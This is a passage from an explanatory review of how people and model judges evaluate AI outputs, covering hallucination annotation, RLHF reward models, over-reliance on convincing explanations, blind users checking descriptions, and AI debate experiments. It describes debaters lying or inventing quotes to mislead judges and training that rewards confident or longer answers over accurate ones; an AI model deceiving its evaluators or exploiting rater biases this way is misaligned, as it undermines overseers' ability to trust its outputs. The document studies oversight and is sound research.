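In Niu and colleagues' study, raters' agreement was 91.8% on whether a response contained hallucinations and 78.8% on exactly which passages were wrong. One reason for the gap is that the second question has many more possible answers. The first has two, while a 168-character response contains over 14,000 different stretches of text that a rater could highlight.

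Mickus and colleagues measured the overlap between two raters' highlights as the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked. If a caption mentions "three mugs" and there are four, one rater might mark "three" and another "three mugs". Both have found the same error, but their overlap is 0.5. Raters were told to mark the minimum that someone would have to change, to prevent such mismatches, but average overlap on the preselected answers was still 0.42. It was 0.31 when a match also required the same error label.

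In one example, a model was asked what the black sheep in a picture was doing. It replied in French that the sheep was grazing, citing its lowered head as evidence. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but one highlighted four separate phrases, another two longer passages, and the third the entire answer. They agreed completely on whether there was an error and what kind it was, but the average overlap between their highlights was only about 0.6.

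Raters have a harder task when one false claim leads to others. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes "event hallucinations", in which a model invents an object and then a story around it, such as a kangaroo that hops near some zebras and seems to be foraging. A rater could count the whole story as one error or count the hopping and foraging separately. Jiang and colleagues found that such stories made up a larger share of hallucinations in longer descriptions, so the problem is probably worse in the detailed answers that users often want.

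The boundaries between error types are also unclear. Mickus and colleagues distinguish inventing something that isn't in the image from misdescribing something that is. In their guidelines, "red bus" is an invention if no bus is visible, while calling a van a "bus" is a misdescription. If the model says "red bus" and the picture shows a red van, the rater has to decide whether the model misidentified the van or made up a bus. Annotators often confused these two categories. On the preselected answers, alpha for the type of error was 0.41 overall and 0.50 when all annotators agreed that there was a hallucination.

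These figures can't all be compared with one another because the corrections for chance agreement differ. The correction is based on the labels' actual frequencies in alpha for error types and on equal frequencies in the yes/no figures, while overlap has no correction. The drops from 0.42 to 0.31 and from 91.8% to 78.8% are fair comparisons, but comparing an alpha of 0.46 with an overlap of 0.42 would be meaningless.

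### Why agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement between raters can show that their ratings are unreliable, but agreement can't show that the ratings are correct. Two raters may both overlook the same object in an image, such as a mug behind a kettle.

When two raters give opposite answers to a yes/no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least half the rate of disagreement. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 29.5% of the random model answers in Mickus and colleagues' dataset, so at least about 15% of individual judgments were wrong. The corresponding minimum for Niu and colleagues is about 4%. The disagreement rate doesn't set a maximum, because errors that both raters make don't show up as disagreement. A third review won't catch these shared errors if it happens only after the first two annotators disagree.

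To measure raters' accuracy directly, researchers need to know which errors an answer contains. One way to know is to plant the errors, as the writers of the human-written answers did. Annotators sometimes marked nothing in an answer with a planted error. Some of these cases may be oversights, but Mickus and colleagues point out that what counts as a hallucination is often subjective, so a careful rater won't always agree that a planted error is an error.

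Another problem with planting errors automatically is that the answer key may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite correct captions to include particular types of hallucination and label the changes. When they checked a random sample, about 30% failed to meet their labelling standard. After GPT-4 cleaned up the labels, a manual check found that over 97% met the standard.

Checking only the final answer against a key can also miss errors that a person would notice. Yasunaga and colleagues collected worked solutions to mathematics and specialist questions about images, all with correct final answers. They hired subject experts to read the reasoning and discarded about 40% of the solutions because the experts found flaws in it.

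Disagreement among raters may contain useful information. Mickus and colleagues record the share of annotators who marked each part of an answer instead of keeping only the majority verdict. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a detection system that has a model predict this share, from one in three for a weak case to three in three for a blatant one. Recording the share preserves a lone rater's judgment, but the number alone doesn't show whether that rater spotted something the others missed or was mistaken.

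### Training on what raters mark

Developers use these ratings to train models, and the way they turn labels into rewards can undo some of the raters' work. Gunjal and colleagues' annotators correctly used the label "analysis" to separate claims they couldn't check from those they could. But one reward model trained on their labels had only two categories and counted analysis as accurate. It gave analysis very high scores, so choosing answers by its scores favoured uncheckable, subjective commentary over description.

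A three-category version worked better. The researchers generated 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one with the best score. In a human evaluation on 50 images, this raised the share of truthful content in InstructBLIP's descriptions from 71% to 87%. Training the model directly on the labelled segments raised the share to 83%. Penalising analysis as an error brought no improvement, possibly because the model then wrote longer descriptions and had no more accurate details to add.

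A reward model can also fail to use evidence that the human raters used. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. The workers saw an image and two answers and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if there was a tie. The reward model trained on these choices also received the image, but it had started as a copy of the model it was supposed to judge and was similarly poor at matching text to pictures. It missed hallucinations, and training against it produced longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

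To solve this, the researchers gave the reward model text that people had already written about the image, either five captions or three explanations of the correct answer. A claim that clearly conflicted with the captions would then score badly even if the reward model couldn't detect the problem in the picture. The researchers compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on general answer quality, as rated by GPT-4, and on MMHal-Bench, a separate hallucination test. Higher scores are better on both.

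| Training | General quality | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers look considerably better without reducing hallucinations. The improvement in the last row can't be credited to the captions alone, because that version also penalized long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

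The hallucination scores are uncertain because the version of GPT-4 that graded the answers couldn't see images and relied on a list of objects and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on answers from two models. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) reported that it couldn't reliably detect hallucinations on the same test because the text descriptions were incomplete, so they used human raters instead.

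### Weighting the words that people corrected

Yu and colleagues also had annotators rewrite the wrong segments of a single answer and leave the rest alone, instead of choosing between two answers. They did this because choosing between two long descriptions is difficult when each has different mistakes, and the choice doesn't show what a correct description would be. If one answer misreads a clock and the other miscounts the people, preferring either one doesn't give the model the right time. Their 1,400 examples averaged 2.65 corrections in about 64 words. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

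Training on these pairs used a variant of direct preference optimisation that gives extra weight to the corrected words. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token, a word or part of a word, given the image, the prompt and the preceding text. The score of an answer *y* is

S(*y*) = (sum of ℓ over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of ℓ over corrected tokens) / (n_u + γ × n_c),

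where n_u and n_c are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens, and γ is greater than 1. The denominator prevents longer answers from scoring higher just because of their length. With 60 unchanged tokens, 4 corrected ones and γ set to 5, for instance, the corrected tokens have 20/80 of the weight, or 25%. Without the extra weighting they would have about 6%.

If *y*⁺ is the corrected answer and *y*⁻ the original, training minimises

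−log σ(β × {[S(*y*⁺) − S_ref(*y*⁺)] − [S(*y*⁻) − S_ref(*y*⁻)]}).

S_ref is the score under a frozen reference copy of the model, σ is the same function as in Lang and colleagues' choice model, and β is a training constant. The loss falls as the model gives the correction a higher score, relative to the original, than the reference copy does. Because the two answers differ mainly in the corrected segments, the model has little chance to learn irrelevant differences in style.

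Yu and colleagues report a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations. This matches the drop in the share of answers that human labellers marked as having errors about objects, from 33.6% to 21.9% on a test of 146 questions. The share with hallucinations of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The corrections weren't the only change, since the researchers also trained the model on a human-labelled set of questions about images and stopped cropping training images, because cropping could remove objects that the text mentioned.

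### Replacing the raters

Both methods from 2023 rely on people to compare or correct answers, while many later methods use other models instead. In the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe successors such as EMPO, which generates preference pairs automatically, and SENTINEL, which uses object detectors to cross-check a model's sentences.

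Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, apply a version of inter-annotator agreement to machines. Two object detectors check whether each object in a description is in the image, and the system accepts their result only if they agree. If they disagree, two vision-language models check the object, and they must also agree. The same two models check attributes and relationships. The model in training then uses the results to rewrite its description and adds missing details, and the system checks the new version. The final description and the original form a training pair.

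With 5,200 pairs, this reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects from 51.4% to 12.2% for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The descriptions also covered less of the image (the coverage score fell from 50.5 to 40.8), so the model avoided some errors by describing less. On MMHal-Bench's open-ended questions, the improvement was much smaller, with the hallucination rate falling from 57% to 53%. For the version with 13 billion parameters, the rate rose from 54% to 58%. The model seems to have improved mainly at avoiding errors about objects because the verifiers are good at detecting objects.

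Lim and colleagues also retested Sun and colleagues' 2023 model. It hallucinated in 42.5% of descriptions on one benchmark, compared with 32.5% for the untreated LLaVA-1.5. The 2023 model came from an earlier version of LLaVA, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison, but it shows that the model's original advantage has disappeared.

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, use a more permissive rule. Two vision-language models review existing preference pairs, and a pair passes if either model approves it. Another model tries to repair the rejected pairs. The researchers then train for a larger gap between the good and bad answers when the errors are more severe. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 53.0% to 36.0%, and coverage fell slightly, from 51.7 to 49.6. But ordinary preference training on the same source data, without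 review or severity weighting, reduced the share to 37.7%. Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to see whether the remaining difference was due to chance, and no person independently checked the pairs the two models had approved.

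## The same claims checked with and without the evidence

Si and colleagues' experiment with 80 people included a group working without the source, which the annotation studies above lacked. All five groups in the experiment judged claims from the same pool.

### Reading the passages or the model's account of them

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset based on Wikipedia articles. Si and colleagues chose claims that take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. For example, one true claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

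ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten passages that some participants saw. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The group that saw only the explanation lacked the passages the model had read, while the group that saw both had the same evidence as the model.

People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Checking a claim took 2.53 minutes with the passages and 1.01 with the explanation. Going by these averages, people who read the model's explanation are as accurate as those who read the evidence and take less than half the time.

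Splitting the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict gives a very different result.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On a true-or-false question, 35% accuracy means people sided with the wrong explanation 65% of the time. They would have been more accurate with no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they didn't notice a problem.

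When people who had only the explanation did reject a wrong one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A reader can catch that mistake without any source, but if an explanation is consistent and misreports the passages, the reader has nothing to compare it with.

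The benefit of the passages depended on whether people also saw a model's explanation. For people with no model answer, the passages raised accuracy by 14 points, from 59% to 73%. For people who already had a wrong explanation, they raised it by only 8 points, from 35% to 43%, and this difference was not statistically significant. When the explanation was right, accuracy was 87% with or without the passages. Oversight usually resembles the cases with an explanation, because the evaluator has a model's answer to judge. The experiment supports the hypothesis that evidence makes ratings more accurate, but it suggests that much of the benefit may disappear when people also see a convincing answer.

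The people who had both the explanations and the passages did use the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the group with passages alone, and most cited the passages when explaining their decisions. But each group had only 16 people, and each person saw only four or five claims with a wrong explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from having both.

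The comparison also measured the value of evidence that people skimmed. Reading all ten passages, which averaged 188 words each, in 2.53 minutes would require a speed of more than 700 words a minute. The interface highlighted keywords, which probably encouraged people to jump to the relevant lines. Some people misjudged claims even with the evidence in front of them. One participant looked for support for the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, found "just a couple" of tours in the passages, and marked the claim true.

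### How often can an explanation be wrong?

The split figures give a rough answer to when an explanation is a better aid than the passages. Let *w* be the share of explanations that are wrong. If accuracy in each column of the table stays the same, the two aids are equally good when

87(1 − *w*) + 35*w* = 79(1 − *w*) + 54*w*.

This simplifies to 8(1 − *w*) = 19*w*, so *w* is 8/27, or about 30%. Below that level, explanations are better than passages because they help more when they are right. Above it, the passages are better because they do less harm when the model is wrong. ChatGPT's explanations were wrong 22% of the time, so they were slightly better on average.

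Si and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 78% to 59.5% when it had to explain the claims from memory, without the passages. If people had trusted those explanations just as much, their accuracy would have been about 66%, below the 73% that people reached with the passages.

The 30% threshold is imprecise because the 8-point advantage of right explanations has a standard error of about 5 points. Moving the advantage by that much in either direction would put the threshold at 14% or 41%. The accuracies might also change, because people who rarely meet an error could become less careful and catch even fewer than 35%. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong seem to have been harder, since people who saw no explanation did worse on them too.

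Suppose, though, that the figures hold for a better model that is wrong only 5% of the time. People would then be right about 84% of the time with its explanations and 78% with the passages, so explanations would be better on average. But people reading the explanations would miss about two in three of the model's remaining errors, while people reading the passages would miss fewer than half. As models become more reliable, the case for showing people the evidence depends more on how much harm the remaining errors do.

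Presenting arguments for both verdicts reduced over-reliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the single explanation was wrong, but it also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. People mostly went with whichever argument seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong verdict. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers by career wins. The supporting argument repeated this, while the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth, and a reader without the record had to choose between two confident statements. In other cases ChatGPT argued for the same verdict both times, even though the researchers had asked it to defend opposite ones, and people sensibly adopted that verdict.

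### Documents inside the task

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and larger experiment, in which 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two documents, which all participants could open in the same window. One group saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was or wasn't certain, and a third saw only the verdict and score in words. Within each group, the researchers varied whether the system was right and whether its certainty was above or below 50%, giving a 3 × 2 × 2 design.

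Participants were asked whether they would use the system's verdict or do more research, not whether the claim was true. The researchers adopted this question after a pilot in which people focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, because the documents were enough to judge the claim. They also added a five-minute limit per claim.

People reported using the documents for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. Explanations came next at 51.8%, followed by the verdict itself at 41.1%. The documents ranked first in all three groups, although their lead wasn't significant in the group with explanations of uncertainty. These figures are self-reported, and everyone had the documents, so the study can't show whether having them made people more accurate.

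Warren and colleagues' study shows that people will open evidence when doing so is easy. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite two earlier question-answering experiments that supplied links to outside pages. People clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time in one, and about 7% of the time in the other, which used health questions. Warren and colleagues suggest that opening a document in the same window takes less effort, but note that a fact-checking task may also have made people more careful. The undergraduates in Ouyang and Narechania's study had received no instructions about references and seldom opened them.

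Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Participants without an explanation did so 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less, though this association was fairly weak.

Even so, the explanations didn't make people significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Participants used 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an ordinary one and 32.1% with an explanation of uncertainty. Warren and colleagues take this to suggest that access to evidence protects people from misleading explanations. That is possible, but Si and colleagues' participants did worse with the passages and a wrong explanation than with the passages alone. The explanations in the newer study pointed to specific parts of the documents, which may have made them easier to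 check. Its participants could also reject a verdict without committing to the opposite one. Repeating the experiment with an extra group that had no documents would help to separate these possibilities.

Participants who opened a document also had to judge whether it was reliable. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to guess their quality from the format and language. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics, although a document with statistics can still be wrong.

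### Descriptions of things the user cannot see

Blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings provide a kind of natural experiment. A sighted person could often check the AI's answer at a glance, but a blind user has to judge it by other means.

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), 12 blind and low-vision people used a phone app to identify 15 packaged products, including regular and diet cola, oregano and dill. They photographed each product, heard the app's label and said whether they thought it was right, going through the whole set twice. The app was right 76% of the time. Participants accepted nearly all of its correct labels but caught, on average, only 49% of the wrong ones.

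Participants could feel a package's shape, texture and weight, which is enough to tell a bag of crisps from a can but not a can of Coca-Cola from a can of Diet Coke. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the two cans are states that produce the same observation, and repeating the observation doesn't help. Participants decided faster the second time, but the share of errors they caught didn't change significantly.

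The study had no sighted comparison group, and four of the 12 participants were legally blind but had more remaining vision than the others, so the 49% figure doesn't measure how much sight would have helped. It may also overstate how often people catch errors in daily life, because participants knew they were looking for them. In interviews, participants discussed the assistive apps they regularly used, which gave 20 pairings of person and app. In nine pairings, they said they never verified the results. In six, they said they had never encountered an error, though they may have missed some.

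Sighted people also have this difficulty. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier speech recognition study of 12 blind and 12 sighted participants, who missed more than half of the errors when they had no visual cues. A doctor checking an automatic transcript after someone had deleted the recording would be in a similar position, with only memory to compare it with.

Blind users have developed ways to make up for the missing evidence. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 of them for *Misfitting With AI*. Many tested an app on things they already knew. One took a photo in a familiar bar and heard the app list brands that the bar didn't sell. Others relied on touch or sound. When an app described a package as a possible ice pop, the user could feel that it was corn on the cob. Participants also asked sighted people, especially when a mistake would be serious, or ran the same picture through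 several apps.

These checks work best on errors that sound wrong. Participants easily recognised "dot corn" as a misreading of "dot com". But when a form gave January 10th as 10/01 and an app read it as October 1st, the mistake didn't sound wrong. Comparing apps can reveal an error without showing the right answer. When one app described an object as a clock and another described it as a hat, one participant wondered whether it was either.

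A sighted user can also see when a photograph is bad. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four vision-language models on 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98% of products in pictures without quality problems, 75% in pictures that were blurred, badly framed or rotated, and 69% in pictures with several problems at once. The paper includes examples of these flawed pictures that sighted people can still recognise. A blind user might not know that a picture has such a problem, because the model's description can sound as fluent as its description of a clear picture.

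Omissions are particularly hard to detect without the source. In a survey by Garg and colleagues, 86 blind and low-vision users said the error they met most often was missing information, such as a brand or an ingredient. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) used three-dimensional computer models to study this problem. Ten blind and low-vision people asked questions about a model and reproduced it in clay, while a sighted researcher played an AI assistant and answered from a script. The answers gave participants a general impression but weren't enough to specify a change to the design, because that required knowing about features they hadn't thought to ask about. True answers can therefore leave someone with a seriously incomplete picture, and checking each one for accuracy wouldn't reveal what was missing.

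### Using disagreement between models as evidence

Comparing several apps' descriptions of a picture takes time, so Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the comparison. Three vision-language models each described a picture three times. Fifteen blind and low-vision users received one description, a list of all nine, or a combined version showing where the models agreed and differed. They had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable. Each format was used 45 times.

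| What users pointed out | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims the picture couldn't confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions and irrelevant remarks | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

The paper's main result, that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined version, comes from the bottom row, which includes false alarms and opinions. The number of false claims they identified rose more sharply, from 7 to 63. False alarms also rose, but less than correct detections, so people weren't simply objecting to everything.

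Part of the increase is probably due to the extra material, since nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. The table doesn't show what share of those mistakes people found. The researchers had also chosen pictures that were likely to make the models disagree, so the method would have fewer disagreements to use on ordinary pictures.

Users flagged 118 items in the combined version, 112 of them because the descriptions were inconsistent. This sometimes misled them, as when one participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. It would be more worrying if all three models misread a label in the same way, because the summary would list the error under points of agreement and make it look more trustworthy. Comparing descriptions can warn a user that something is uncertain, but someone still has to look at the picture to find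 out which description is right.

People who saw only one description had to judge it by how it was written. They objected most often to a lack of detail, and sometimes to hedging such as "appears to be". One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no hedging, although descriptions of that chart were among those with the most factual errors.

### Confident wording

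Sighted raters make the same mistake when an answer is hard to check. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone by giving models hidden instructions to write either with authority, as if they knew the subject well, or with caution, as if they barely knew it. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and gave step-by-step instructions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate which errors were really there.

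The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, when there were actually fewer, according to the researchers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

The study also counted inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresented information in the request, such as the article it was supposed to summarise. Raters could check for these errors using the material on their screen, but they still missed more of them when the answer was worded assertively. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because raters were swayed by tone even when they had the source. However, the study didn't compare raters with and without the source, or measure how closely the crowdworkers checked each answer against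 the request.

Raters' general impression of an answer affected their judgments of fact in other ways. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. Raters marked these irrelevant answers as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make the statements in them any less true. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer and 0.64 on whether the answer contained factual errors. The researchers attributed the gap partly to the effort of checking facts.

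These habits matter when developers train models on ratings. A separate group of crowdworkers scored each answer's overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. Training on such scores could reward a model for sounding confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and the models differed in many ways besides feedback training.

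Someone rating a translation without the original text has the same problem. They can judge how natural the sentences sound, but they can't tell a fluent mistranslation from an accurate translation.

### Taking the image away from a model judge

Researchers can test the effect of removing evidence more cleanly with a model judge than with a person, because the model can rate the same answer twice without remembering the first attempt. In one test in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), model judges accepted or rejected answers to questions about images, first with the real image and then with a blank one. The question, the answer and any accompanying explanation stayed the same.

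Counting only the wrong answers that a judge rejects would be misleading, since a judge that rejects everything catches every error. The study therefore also uses a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A judge that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2. One that rejects 84% of both has a d′ of 0, because its decisions carry no information about which answers are right.

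d′ was lower with the blank image in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. The conditions included answers with no explanation and with several kinds of explanation, so the image was useful whether or not the judge had a written argument to consider. However, a judge might take a blank image as evidence that an answer describing a busy street is false, whereas a person who knew the picture was missing would not.

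A model given an image may not make full use of it. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on questions about images. It replaced the models' detailed internal representations of the image with coarse averages, and separately did the same for the text that followed the image. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points without the visual detail and 25.9 points without the textual detail. Some of the larger drop is to be expected, because the text contained the question and the possible answers. The small drop from losing visual detail is more informative, and two of the models did slightly better without it. The study didn't test the models as judges of other models' answers, but a judge built on one of them could have the image and still decide mostly from the text.

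## Showing a judge part of the evidence: pixels, quotes and citations

An evaluator may be able to settle a question by seeing only a small part of a source. If two advisers disagree about whether a 200-page lease allows subletting, one clause may be enough, as long as the evaluator knows that the clause is in the lease. Irving and colleagues built this idea into debate. Their models can show the judge small parts of material that is too large to review, but the method works only if the models can't fake those parts. Without such evidence, debate can't settle a factual question such as whether a coin landed heads or tails.

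### Guessing a digit from six pixels

The researchers tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two programs see the digit and compete to convince a judge, a neural network that doesn't see it. The judge has already learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, and it isn't trained further during the game.

One player must be honest and the other must lie. Suppose the image shows a 5. The honest player claims 5, and the liar picks another digit, say 8. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time. They can't misreport a pixel, but they can choose any pixel that is part of the digit rather than the black background. The liar would probably choose pixels on the lower right curve, where a 5 and an 8 look alike. The honest player would look for a spot where a 5 has a stroke and an 8 usually doesn't, such as the top left corner.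 After six pixels, three from each player, the judge scores the two claimed digits, and the higher score wins.

Both players are very good at this because, before each move, a search program tries 10,000 continuations and uses the judge's scores to see who would win. The researchers also ran separate games for all nine possible lies about each image and credited the honest player only if every lie failed.

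They compared this game with two others. In one, there are no players, and the judge sees random pixels and picks from all ten digits. In the other, the players choose the pixels, but the liar doesn't have to name a digit in advance and wins if the judge's top choice is any wrong digit.

| How the judge decides | Correct with six pixels | Correct with four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, choice of ten digits | 59.4% | 48.2% |
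| Players' pixels, choice of ten digits | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Players' pixels, choice of two digits, liar commits in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |

The paper's main result is that accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The figures in each pair aren't directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits with no opponent for the lower one, but only between the true digit and the liar's best lie for the higher one. The middle row is a fairer comparison with the first, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. Letting the players pick the pixels raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four, even though the liar picked half of them.

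The further gain in the last row comes from the liar having to commit to one wrong digit. Once the liar has committed to 8, the honest player can choose pixels that count against an 8 in particular, and the liar can't switch to 3 when the pixels start to favour it. Having fewer digits to choose from wouldn't produce the gain by itself, because if the pixels stayed the same, beating each of the nine wrong digits in turn would be equivalent to scoring highest of all ten.

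Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules didn't let players reveal black pixels. An 8 has strokes almost everywhere that a 5 does, so the best evidence that a 5 isn't an 8 is the gap in its lower left, which is black.

### How one pixel can support a whole argument

Irving and colleagues also designed a game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate.

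In their example, Alice truthfully says the picture shows a cat and draws a small rectangle around its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, can't admit there is an eye there, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle and replies that grass would also be green at its top or bottom. Bob now needs another lie to explain why it isn't. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals that pixel.

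Most of Alice's statements never need this kind of proof. If she lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could win by revealing that pixel, so if he reveals none, the judge can take her statement as true. Because any pixel can be checked, both debaters are careful about all of them. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they only played the game informally.

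The same principle works for much larger claims. Suppose Alice says there are 180 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to 180, so at least one is wrong, and Bob tells the judge which. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After ten splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do ten additions and test one number, instead of testing about a thousand.

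Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect players, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer directly can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. They present this as an analogy, since real models aren't perfect players and people aren't algorithms. The argument also depends on the opponent recognising the lie and wanting to expose it. If Bob didn't notice that one of Alice's figures was wrong, or chose not to mention it, the judge wouldn't know which number to test.

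### Quotes that a program has checked

Experiments with written sources use quotations in place of pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters marked their quotations with tags, and a program labelled each one as verified if it exactly matched text in the story and as unverified if it didn't. The researchers told the judge to trust only the verified quotations.

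The quotations in Michael and colleagues' experiment worked in much the same way. Each of the two debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, which limited each round to about 1.8% of a story. The judge saw these excerpts highlighted in the debate and also listed in story order. Debates between humans lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, but judges still chose the right answer 84% of the time.

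Khan and colleagues argue that without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell. To test how much quotes matter, they ran debates and consultancies with both arguments and quotes, with arguments alone, and with quotes alone. GPT-4-Turbo played both the advisers and the judge.

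Removing the quotes made the judge less accurate, because lying became easier. The judge was much more accurate when it saw only the quotes than when it saw both quotes and arguments. The advisers' arguments therefore seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one, at least with this judge. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because people find them natural to read and models normally explain their answers. They ran this comparison only with a model as judge, and people might find a few quotes on their own harder to interpret.

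Verification also depends on the judge paying attention to the labels. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite being told to ignore them. Weaker debaters were more likely to make up quotes, while stronger ones used longer verified quotes.

Someone also has to find the decisive passage. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' study got a debate wrong, it was usually because the model defending the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotes. Among debates between people, Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of those the judge got wrong. The GPT-4 debaters in their study were worse at this than people. They revealed about 127 characters of new text from the story per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted had already appeared in the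 debate.

### When the judge has only descriptions

Unlike a pixel or a verified quote, a description of a photograph is testimony. The judge learns what somebody says is in the picture but has no part of the picture to compare it with. Adhikari and Lapata's "blind" judge works entirely from testimony, since it receives only the two sighted models' descriptions of the image and two rounds of argument.

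The models in this study debate only when they disagree, and each argues for the answer it originally gave rather than one the researchers assigned. The judge lists their supporting claims, rates them for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checks whether each model's claims fit that model's own description of the image. In the consultancy version, a single model describes the image, argues for its answer and responds to the judge's questions.

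| Model | With the judge, debate | With the judge, consultancy | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

The figures cover only questions on which the model disagreed with at least one of the others. On those questions, a judge who never saw the image gave better answers than any of the models alone, and debate worked better than consultancy, perhaps partly because a single adviser is hard to contradict. In consultancy, three of the four models persuaded the judge much more often than they were right, while in debate the models' success in persuading the judge roughly matched their accuracy.

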